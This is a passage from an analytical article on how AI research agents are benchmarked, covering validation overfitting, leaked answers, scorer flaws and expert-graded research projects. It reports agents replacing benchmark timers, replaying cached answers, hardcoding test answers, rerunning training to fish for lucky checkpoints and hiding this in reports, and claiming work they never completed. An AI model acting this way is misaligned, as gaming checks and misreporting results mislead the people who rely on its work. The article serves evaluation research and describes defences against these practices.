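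The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what happens over thousands of attempts. Suppose the feedback from the validation set can take at most M different forms, so that the agent can end up with at most M different models. For scores between 0 and 1 and n validation examples, the validation scores of all these models are, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of their true values. Bertran and colleagues apply this to an agent that makes 50 attempts, learns only whether each one is an improvement, and improves seven times. That allows about 14 million sequences of feedback. With 5,000 examples and a 5% risk of error divided equally among the seven improvements, the guarantee is 4.7 percentage points. For 5,000 attempts and 20 improvements, the same formula gives about 11 points, which is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 examples, it gives 3.6 points. Actual errors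 may be far smaller than these limits, but an agent that searches longer needs more validation data to have the same guarantee.

The findings from 2019 therefore apply best to agents that see only scores, make ordinary changes to a recipe and have a large validation set. They apply poorly to small sets, such as the 16 examples in some of Hu and Tang's loops. They also give less reason to trust the last small gains of a long search, because overfitting too slight to reorder models several points apart can still wipe out a gain of a tenth of a point. The findings give no assurance when the agent can find the answers or trick the scorer.

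### Leaked answers in molecular optimization

In molecular optimization, an agent proposes molecules and a scorer rates each one for a desired property. PMO, a widely used benchmark, has 23 such tasks. One scores molecules by their similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug. An agent with this information can propose celecoxib without any search.

Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, measured how much such knowledge contributes. Their agent used GPT-4o mini and could score 50 molecules per task. They measured its performance by the area under the curve of its best score so far, with a maximum area of 0.98 per task. The agent received the task's name, a description of the scorer and a list of reference molecules in the standard condition, but only the scores of the molecules it tried in the blind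 condition. The total area over eight tasks, with three runs each, was 5.55 in the standard condition and 1.77 in the blind condition.

The effect varied greatly between tasks, as these four of the eight show:

| Task | Standard | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the dopamine receptor DRD2 | 0.980 | 0.096 |
| Rediscovering celecoxib | 0.980 | 0.202 |
| Matching properties of fexofenadine, an antihistamine | 0.809 | 0.516 |
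| Drug-likeness (QED) | 0.843 | 0.836 |

For DRD2, the reference list included haloperidol, a known drug that scores about 0.99 by itself. Drug-likeness scores hardly changed because they come from a general formula, with no particular molecule to look up. In the full set of tasks, valsartan_smarts was also unaffected, but only because the agent scored almost zero in both conditions.

Qin and colleagues also ran all 23 tasks once under each combination of conditions. The agent's total score was 14.44 with all the information and 13.98 when they hid only the names and descriptions. It fell to 6.07 when they removed only the references, and to 4.85 when they hid everything. Most of the advantage therefore came from the references. A simple program without a language model, which submitted the references and then made small changes to the best molecule, scored 12.16, or 84% of the full agent's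 total. REINVENT, an older method without a language model, had a published score of 7.06.

These results come from one agent with a small model, and stronger models keep more of their advantage. Qin and colleagues cite SEISMO, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. Removing the task descriptions cut its score by more than half, from 18.12 to 8.50, but it still beat REINVENT. A strong model may also recognize the task even when names are hidden. In one of five blind runs on DRD2, Opus 4.5 at its third step proposed a structure typical of drugs for that receptor, and its score rose from 0.0002 to 0.64. One such run could be luck. Looking up known drugs is useful to a chemist who wants variants of them, but it is poor evidence that an agent searches efficiently.

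Leaks affect MLE-bench too. Its official repository, *MLE-Bench*, lists four competitions whose public files reveal test answers. In early 2026, the top agent on the leaderboard won medals in 77.8% of attempts, and its developers had disclosed that it used leaked labels. The best agents without such a disclosure won medals in 61.3%, which is 16.5 points lower. Four competitions out of 75 can add at most 5.3 points, so the listed leaks explain no more than a third of this lead. They could easily explain the 1.4-point lead of the second-ranked agent, which also used leaked labels and won medals in 62.7%.

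### Test functions with the answer at the centre

A benchmark can also give away its answer through a regular pattern. Researchers have often tested optimization methods on functions whose best point is at the centre of the allowed range, where every variable is zero. In 2022, Jakub Kudela examined seven recently published methods and found that they all contained an operation that pulled candidates toward the centre. Suppose a method multiplies a coordinate by a random number between 0 and 1 at every step. A coordinate that starts at 100 will average about 0.0001 after 20 steps, so the method looks excellent on these functions even though it ignores the scores. When Kudela moved the best points away from the centre, the apparent advantage largely disappeared.

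A second experiment by Qin and colleagues shows a similar effect in chemistry. They asked agents to modify 50 molecules to bind more strongly to a protein, as estimated by a docking program. A random walk, which added small groups of atoms at random places on the molecule's rings, improved the docking score by 0.98 on average and met the success criterion for 60% of the molecules. The language-model agent improved the score by 0.81 on average and met the criterion for 36%. The random walk did well because the docking program tends to favour larger and more fat-soluble molecules, and the few changes the walk could make, such as adding a chlorine atom, often produce them. An agent's docking score is therefore weak evidence that it understands chemistry unless it beats this baseline.

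### Faulty scorers for GPU kernels

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes GPU kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but outsiders could not verify them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on Hackster, quotes the company's explanation that the agent had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results.

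Seven months later, Sakana AI published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some of the excluded tasks compared the agent's kernel with needlessly slow code. Others had outputs so small that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error, or outputs that barely changed with the input. Kernels that exploited such flaws appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. Just three false speed-ups of 100 times among 200 tasks would raise the average by about 1.5.

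Sakana AI also built a new test system, robust-kbench. It checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, measures its speed in more than one way, and includes practical tasks such as running an image classifier. KernelBench's maintainers revised their benchmark too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes the improved tasks and tests, along with common tricks such as calling existing library functions instead of writing a kernel.

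Other teams found similar exploits. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system made kernels appear 18 times faster by moving work to places the timer did not measure, without changing their real speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions. Of these, 259 calculated with lower precision than the task required, 134 replaced the timing functions, and 67 saved correct answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the speed test. Replacing the timing functions is cheating under any rules, but lower precision is often a sensible engineering choice, so the total depends partly on how much precision the benchmark requires.

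The problem extends well beyond kernels. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could trick the scorer on 323 of them, or 16%, when they knew only the task description. The share of published successes that relied on such an exploit may be much lower.

### Defences and their costs

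A sequestered test, which neither the agent nor its developers can see during development, is the most direct protection against overfitting. It leaves less data for training, but when *AIRA2* set aside 20% of its labelled data for scoring and selection, its agents gained far more from reliable scores than they lost from the smaller training set. The test has to stay sequestered, because developers who check their agent's score on it after every change will gradually tune the agent to it.

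Fresh problems protect against memorized and leaked answers, especially if they were created after the agent's language model finished training. Their main drawback is that scores become harder to compare with earlier results. MLE-bench's maintainers have postponed repairs to known leaks because the changes would invalidate existing leaderboard results, and they plan to release the fixes in a second version. New problems may also be harder than the old ones, as the new ImageNet images apparently were, so a lower score on them does not prove that the old score was inflated.

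Testing an agent while giving it less information can be much cheaper than creating new problems. All the language-model calls for Qin and colleagues' PMO results together cost $0.62. An agent with a large modern model would cost more, but the program that only submits and edits known molecules needs no language model.

A separate evaluator runs each candidate outside the agent's reach, so the agent can't replace the timer or report its own score. This requires extra hardware and engineering, and it doesn't help if the scorer measures the wrong thing, as with the incomplete schedules in Oved and colleagues' study.

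Audits can catch such cases, and reviewers can keep the work manageable by starting with the best results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the reviewers started with the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness check and worked down the list until they found one that neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch, or until none remained.

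Automated audits can miss real flaws and raise false alarms. Sakana AI's language-model checkers, which look for ordinary programming errors, were right 73% to 82% of the time. Bertran and colleagues used their short-description test as an audit and caught all 38 overfitted models, but it also flagged 6 of the 64 others, and each check requires training a new model. Zhong and colleagues look for flaws in the scorer, using one AI system to attack it and another to repair it. This saves people from fixing every task by hand, but the attacker may miss exploits that a more capable agent would find, so benchmark maintainers would need to repeat the audit as models improve.

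## Benchmarks that compare agents with published solutions

Even a trustworthy score needs a baseline, and several benchmarks from 2026 use solutions published by human researchers. The agent has a fixed time to improve on each solution, and the main result is its win rate or average gain. Current agents do well on these tests in many fields, but how much they gain depends partly on how good the published solution was.

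### Expert solutions to a hundred problems

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) tested four agents on 100 expert-reviewed problems from active research in 23 scientific domains. An agent starts from a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Its result is then compared, on a common scale, with an established expert solution evaluated under comparable conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, with wins in all five broad areas of science. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), the final scores came from hidden tests, and the other two agents, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, also beat some of the expert solutions.

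The gap between Opus's 86% and Sol's 81% is too small to rank the two agents. Even if Opus won every problem that Sol won, plus five more, two equally good agents would differ by that much about 6% of the time by chance. But chance does not explain the high win rates. With 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval for Opus's 86% runs from about 78% to 92%.

On average, both agents passed the expert solutions within the first two hours. Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods of the field. Much ordinary research does the same, and doing it in 23 domains takes more knowledge than any one person has. The agents may also have been fast because many of the expert solutions were easy to improve. A win rate can't show whether this is true, because it counts an improvement of 0.1% as much as a doubling.

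### Gains on twenty scientific benchmarks

AGENT4SCI, the testbed in *Automating ML for Science*, measures agents' margins over existing solutions on 20 published benchmarks from 11 scientific fields. The tasks include forecasting how much carbon forests hold and calculating how power flows through a grid. Each task involves training a machine-learning model, and the agent starts from the best model in the benchmark's paper.

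In a pilot study, agents received the original papers, code and data for 12 tasks. They gamed the evaluation on five of them by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, replacing the official metric with one of their own, or writing the final answers directly into the code. The researchers do not assume bad intent. Many of the original repositories had no fixed data split or clear definition of the metric, so an agent had to make choices, some of which raised its score.

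The researchers then rebuilt every benchmark, reran the published model to check its result, and split the evaluation into three stages. The agent being tested works only with training and validation data. A second agent, in a separate environment, scores the saved model on the held-out test data. A third agent checks the logs for cheating. It found none in the main runs, and auditors built on models from three companies each caught all five known cases from the pilot. This is good evidence against crude cheating, but because those five cases were conspicuous, they provide little evidence of how well the auditors would catch subtle cheating.

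Each agent had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours per benchmark. The table gives the gains as percentages of the starting score. The third column leaves out the two benchmarks with the largest gains, PFDelta (power flow) and Mars-Bench (images of Mars).

| Agent | Mean gain | Mean gain without the two | Benchmarks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.4% | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 6.0% | 19 of 20 |
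| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 4.4% | 14 of 20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 4.2% | 16 of 20 |

Two benchmarks account for most of the spread between the agents. Without them, Sonnet leads Opus, and Gemini and Codex are nearly level.

At least one agent improved on the published best in all 20 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four agents tried each benchmark. If every result were equally likely to land above or below the starting score, at least one of four agents would beat it 94% of the time, and all 20 benchmarks would show an improvement 27% of the time. The individual results are more convincing, because agents improved the held-out score in 67 of 80 cases, compared with about 40 expected by chance.

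Gemini's average also leaves out failed runs. On 7 of the 20 benchmarks, Gemini finished without saving a usable model, and the researchers repeated the whole search. When the task was to remove noise from dark-matter data, Gemini needed five attempts to produce a model that could be scored, and that model had the largest gain of any agent (14.0%). Someone who ran Gemini once per benchmark would have had no usable model about a third of the time.

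To measure how much luck affected the search, the researchers ran Opus three more times on six benchmarks. On five of them, its gains were similar each time, such as 44.3% to 47.6% on Mars-Bench. On PFDelta, the four runs gained 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, because only two of them found a better objective for training the model. If the last run had been the main one, Opus's overall average would have fallen from 10.4% to 8.7%, below Sonnet's. The variation on this one benchmark is enough to justify the researchers' decision not to rank agents by these averages.

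### Routine engineering and added instructions

Most of the gains came from familiar techniques, such as larger models, better learning-rate schedules, data augmentation and newer pretrained networks. Opus repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative idea. Agents also narrowed their search too early. When they found something that worked in the first hour, they often spent the rest of the run adjusting its learning rate and seed.

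This engineering went beyond adjusting existing settings. In the comparison described earlier, tuning alone produced about half of Opus's gain on DART-Eval (regulatory DNA) and TIDMAD (dark matter), but less than a tenth on Mars-Bench and PFDelta.

The researchers then wrote three sets of instructions to correct these habits. The first was to review the literature before starting and try bold ideas before safe ones. The second covered how to keep all the GPUs busy, and the third was an hourly checklist for the agent to check whether it was "just tweaking hyperparameters". Opus's mean gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. On PFDelta, Opus trained the model directly on how much its predictions violated the laws of electrical circuits, which requires no labelled answers, and then used the predictions as a starting point for solving the grid's equations. The gain rose from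 64.4% to 91.0%.

The instructions contained nothing specific to any benchmark, but the researchers wrote them after studying failures on these same 20 benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Codex also did worse with the instructions on 8 of the 20. Still, a score from a minimal prompt can understate what a model can do, and the higher score is partly due to the people who worked out what to tell the model.

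### How strong the published solutions are

Sixteen of the 20 benchmarks come from conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Such a paper's main contribution is its data, so its authors have less reason to perfect the accompanying model. The preparation of AGENT4SCI shows how much these models can still be improved. On DART-Eval, the researchers trained all of the published model's weights instead of a small added set, which raised its score by about 6% before any agent started. Opus then added 6.1%. On MassSpecGym, where a model identifies molecules from mass spectra, they chose which version of the model to keep by its accuracy instead of its loss. This raised the score by about 10%, and Opus then added 7.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 assisted with this preparation, but the changes were simple and the original authors could have made them.

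Mars-Bench has another kind of weakness, because it tuned the settings of a model that suited the task poorly. To detect volcanic cones in images, Opus replaced a 2017 detector, RetinaNet, with one from 2015, Faster R-CNN, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. ProteinGym, on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, is at the other extreme. Its starting point was the top method on a public leaderboard, and the four agents' gains ranged from −0.7% to 1.1%.

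These cases suggest that much of an agent's percentage gain reflects how strong the baseline is. But poor tuning does not explain the overall pattern, since Opus's median gain was 6.2% on the ten baselines that their creators had tuned and 5.6% on the other ten. With ten benchmarks in each group, though, this comparison could miss a moderate difference.

A model that scores higher can also be slower to run. With the added instructions, Opus's models for three of the image benchmarks took more than ten times as long to make predictions as the originals, because they were larger or combined several networks. The original authors might also have scored higher if they had accepted slower predictions. On the forest-carbon benchmark, however, Opus found a design that was more accurate and roughly 500 times faster than the original.

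Widely used systems are a harder test for agents than the models in dataset papers. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares agents with heavily engineered systems for building and running language models. In the table, "mid-training" means a stage between general pre-training and final post-training.

| Task | Established system | Its result | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 | 14.17 | 12.77 |
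| Mid-training | PRISM | 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Post-training | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 |
| Serving a model (dollars earned per GPU-hour) | SGLang | 8.18 | 11.52 |
| Software for running an agent | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 |
| Serving within response-time limits | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 |

Opus 5.5 won five of the six comparisons and nearly tied the sixth. Only one other agent beat SGLang, and no other agent beat Claude Code. Some of these systems may be easier to beat than their reputation suggests. For example, OLMo 2 dates from 2024, and an agent can use methods published since then. But careless baselines are unlikely to explain all five wins.

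Researchers can also check a baseline by running it themselves. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) did this for scheduling problems, in which a program assigns operations to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. On large problems with a structure that a general solver does not exploit, the agents' programs matched or beat both the published schedules and two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, which were given the same budget. This rules out the possibility that the published schedules were poor only because earlier researchers had used less computing time.

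The same work found that published results can be too good as well as too weak. It proved new lower limits on the length of some schedules. Eleven published values were below these limits, so no schedule for the distributed problem files can achieve them. An agent judged against those values would lose however well it did. Another eight published schedules were optimal, so an agent could match them but not beat them.

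Another way to judge a gain is to compare it with the improvement that people made from the same starting point. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench*, which covers seven machine-learning research competitions, includes this kind of measure alongside the plain gain. It can be written as

(agent's score − baseline score) / (best human score − baseline score).

If the baseline scores 50, the best human solution 60 and the agent 55, the agent has improved on the baseline by 10% but achieved only half of the human improvement. A weaker baseline would raise both figures, but the agent's share of the human improvement exceeds 100% only if the agent beats the best human solution. *ResearchGym* allows a similar comparison by giving the agent the data and baselines from five conference papers but withholding the method that each paper proposed.

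Together, the wins are good evidence that agents can apply known methods competently across many fields, and some of the wins were against well-engineered systems. The percentage gains are much weaker evidence of how capable the agents are. The 46% gain on Mars-Bench mostly required choosing a better detector, and the 1% gain on ProteinGym may have been harder to achieve.

### Invented worlds with hidden rules

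An agent may know the best methods for a published problem, or even its solution, from its training data. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha of ARIA, a British research funding agency, avoided this by inventing worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. Their paper *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes two tests that use an agent called Albert. Albert proposes hypotheses, chooses an experiment, runs it with simulated instruments and repeats the process.

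In the first test, Albert has up to 24 hours to discover the rules of each of five worlds, which resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each world has about five rules. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every causal relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three rules in any other world.

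Every model had three runs in each world, and only the best run counted. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in any run, independently of the others. It averages two rules per run, a score of 0.40, but its best of three runs averages 2.9 rules, or 0.58. A model that always finds the same two rules scores 0.40 whether the runs are averaged or only the best one counts. The score therefore reflects what a model can sometimes discover, but not what to expect from one run. The test also has no penalty for false rules, so a model that submits three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as one that submits only the three correct ones.

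Rowstron and Chadha report a significant increase in capability over six months of model releases. Every model had three runs, so the scoring rule alone would not produce a rising trend among equally capable models. But a newer model would also score higher if its results only varied more, and the individual runs would be needed to separate greater capability from greater variability.

The second test, the Alloy Benchmark, has 50 attempts for each combination of model and setup. Albert chooses the amounts of 40 compounds to make a material with the best properties. The first 15 experiments do not affect the score, but each further one lowers it. The measurements are noisy, but a noise-free simulator scores the final material, so a lucky measurement does not raise the final score, although it can mislead an agent that does not check it.

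Fifty runs can reveal failures that three would usually miss. When Albert could write its own code, many of its runs failed, often because it wrote optimizers that needed more memory or time than was available. Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average when it could write code, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Overall, neither writing code nor remembering earlier strategies reliably improved the scores.

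However, all 50 attempts face the same hidden material, so they measure performance on one problem very precisely but provide little information about performance on others. The runs with memory are also not independent, because an agent can leave advice for the next run. Even without a memory feature, some agents in early tests tried to read the logs of previous runs, until Rowstron and Chadha isolated them. If an agent can read those logs, its tenth run could succeed because of what the first nine found, which would invalidate any best-of-k estimate.

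*Unsatz* (2026) tests scientific discovery without telling agents what form the answer takes, and it spreads its runs over many more problems. In the main comparison, nine agents each attempted 80 worlds once. GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. Astra solved 12 worlds that Fable did not, and Fable solved 2 that Astra did not. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

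As in *Accelerate Bench*, repeated runs gave unreliable results on single tasks but fairly stable totals. When the two leading agents tried a world again, the outcome changed in 22% of cases. DeepSeek's totals in three rounds of all 80 worlds were 18, 18 and 16. For comparing the general ability of agents, one run on each of 80 problems is more useful than the best of three runs on five. Fifty runs on one problem are better for estimating how often an agent will fail at that task.

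### Research without a visible score

In most of these tests, the agent knows what it should improve, but in FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented in November 2026, it has to work out how to measure progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that each agent had 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs for each of 25 machine-learning problems. One problem was to pre-train a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights. The agents had no direct access to the criteria for judging the final result.

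None of the five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 0.523 on a normalized scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Under the same 12-hour limit, Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of Xuan's problems.

The hidden criteria may explain the difference, since an agent can spend 12 hours improving its result on the wrong measure. But the problems may also be harder, or Synthetic Sciences may have set a higher standard than a typical published solution. The company has released 15 of the 25 problems and complete records of the agents' work. Running those 15 again with the criteria visible would show how much of the shortfall comes from having to choose a measure.

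## Open-ended research graded by experts

Many research projects have no score for an agent to improve. The researcher has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an approach. In 2026 several groups gave agents whole projects like this, or single steps from them, and judged the results against a published human advance or by standards that experts helped set. The agents did much worse than they did on Xuan's problems, where they started from a working program.

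### Recovering a known improvement

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a test called InnovationEval to see whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two agents, built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

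The agents had to find a method that improved on the baseline about as much as SDPO did, but it did not have to be SDPO. The measure is therefore the fraction of SDPO's gain that they recovered, much like MLRC-Bench's comparison with human improvement.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's recovered 35% on a generous assessment, apparently by copying older methods that Sol had access to.

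Sol's method also made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of elapsed time. Suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO reaches 60 after ten hours. A slower method that reaches 51.5 after ten hours and 53.5 after twenty has recovered 35% of the gain by the end, but only 15% in the time SDPO needed. Sol's adjusted figure was 15%. This figure also leaves out gains that fell outside the task's rules, so slowness may not explain the whole drop.

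Comparing methods at equal time is reasonable because anyone with twenty hours could also train longer with SDPO. But it can be unfair to a method that starts slowly and finishes higher. The ranking of the two versions of Sakana AI's evolution strategy similarly depended on the budget.

The test is also demanding because Epoch AI chose SDPO, a method that had worked. Many research groups try new training methods, and most of their ideas probably fail, so the agents were competing with something like the best of an unknown number of human attempts. Another team of experts with the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short. The result is good evidence that one project by these agents would rarely produce an advance as large as SDPO, but it doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

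### Repeated trainings and misleading reports

When their methods failed to help, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's report omitted them.

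Repeating a training run and keeping the best result can produce what looks like a substantial part of a real advance. If the noise between runs were a fifth of SDPO's gain, the best of ten identical runs would appear to recover about 31% of that gain, even with a useless method. Repeating runs is good practice when the report gives the average and the number of repeats, but these agents reported their best result and omitted the number of repeats.

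Owen and Bye think the behaviour was probably reward hacking, raising a score without doing the intended task. They do not settle how much of it was due to deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Evaluators can guard against it by training with each submitted recipe several times themselves. Prime Intellect similarly required eight training runs on fixed seeds.

The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were, which new training runs would not reveal. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. A person had to read the agents' reasoning to find this out. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the benefit of automating it. The benefit that remains depends on how much less work it takes to check the research than to do it.

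Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its report. Fable 5.1 abandoned an attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments, then presented a different change that contributed little as its main innovation. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

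### Projects graded by the original researchers

InnovationEval can test invention only in models that have not seen the answer, and a published answer soon reaches new models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using papers that were not yet public. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the central question of one of these papers, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission.

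The usual alternative is to send an agent's papers to blind peer review, but reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

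Kirgis and colleagues used research questions based on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about measuring and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a certain kind of prediction model is given data that no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional money for GPUs and full web access. The researchers who submitted the papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

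The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the study's own collaborators. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found some minor findings interesting. But the experiments used small or artificial datasets, the conclusions went beyond the evidence, and the writing was hard to follow.

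Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes in the agents' logs:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. The one studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. Their automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
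- They rarely went back to try a fundamentally different approach. The agent working on the detector rejected six ideas within 14 hours and then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist.
- They used their resources poorly, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

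These categories overlap, and the collaborators disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or an early commitment that the agents could not abandon.

### Graders who knew the source

The graders could have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had spent months developing their own answers to the same questions. Some of the evidence against the papers, such as the page limit and the small datasets, doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it was given no good papers, so it might reject everything.

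One external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that this tool can't be trusted on its own, and that reviewers with access to an agent's code and records find failures that may not be visible in the paper alone.

The setup may have held the agents back. A software bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had been working on. Cong Lu, who helped create Sakana AI's AI Scientist, told *Nature* that a more tightly controlled framework would easily fix some of the problems, according to a Chinese translation of the journal's news story. Sayash Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and had extended the deadline.

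Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the setup had caused the failures. Nearly all of them recurred, although this agent did find a real dataset to work with. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused, whereas the first agents had spent too little. A framework that enforces a spending plan might correct both errors, which gives Lu's objection some support. It is less obvious how a framework would teach an agent to recognize that its result is uninteresting.

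The small number of projects is a more serious limit. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail on two projects in a row 49% of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against that forecast. The logs are more informative than the scores because they show how the agents failed.

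Kapoor and some of his colleagues were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that these doubts could have influenced the study and say they would like people who disagree to join the core team. They released the reviews from both projects, and the agent's paper and logs from the project whose source is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

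### Fifteen open problems and a list of conditions

Grading by authors takes days per paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to specify in advance what a successful follow-up project would have to establish, so that a language model could do the grading. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these projects.

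The conditions form a rubric, a list of specific questions with passing and failing answers. They fall into three groups:

- Integrity conditions ask whether the work is trustworthy, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs.
- Completeness conditions cover the required files and records.
- Sufficiency conditions ask whether the results meet the scientist's standard.

The agents could read all the conditions before they started. They had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times if their work was unfinished.

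Nine agents each wrote one paper per project, for a total of 135 submissions. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had never completed in 68. The table shows six of the agents. The other three, built on Chinese open models, also failed every integrity check.

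| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing the integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8's record is surprising, because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two projects with the same model. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence turned against them. One likely reason for the difference is that their main agent was told to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the papers. The integrity rubric also covers more than reward hacking, since a paper can fail it through a careless mismatch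 with the code. But carelessness can't explain all the failures, because 9 of Opus 4.8's 15 papers claimed work it had not completed.

Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 submissions and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one case, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then based its completion check on the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 experiments done. In 34 submissions, agents noticed that they had missed a requirement but wrote it up as a limitation or carried on with a weaker solution. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same reluctance to start again, so it is not limited to their two projects.

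### How strict the conditions are

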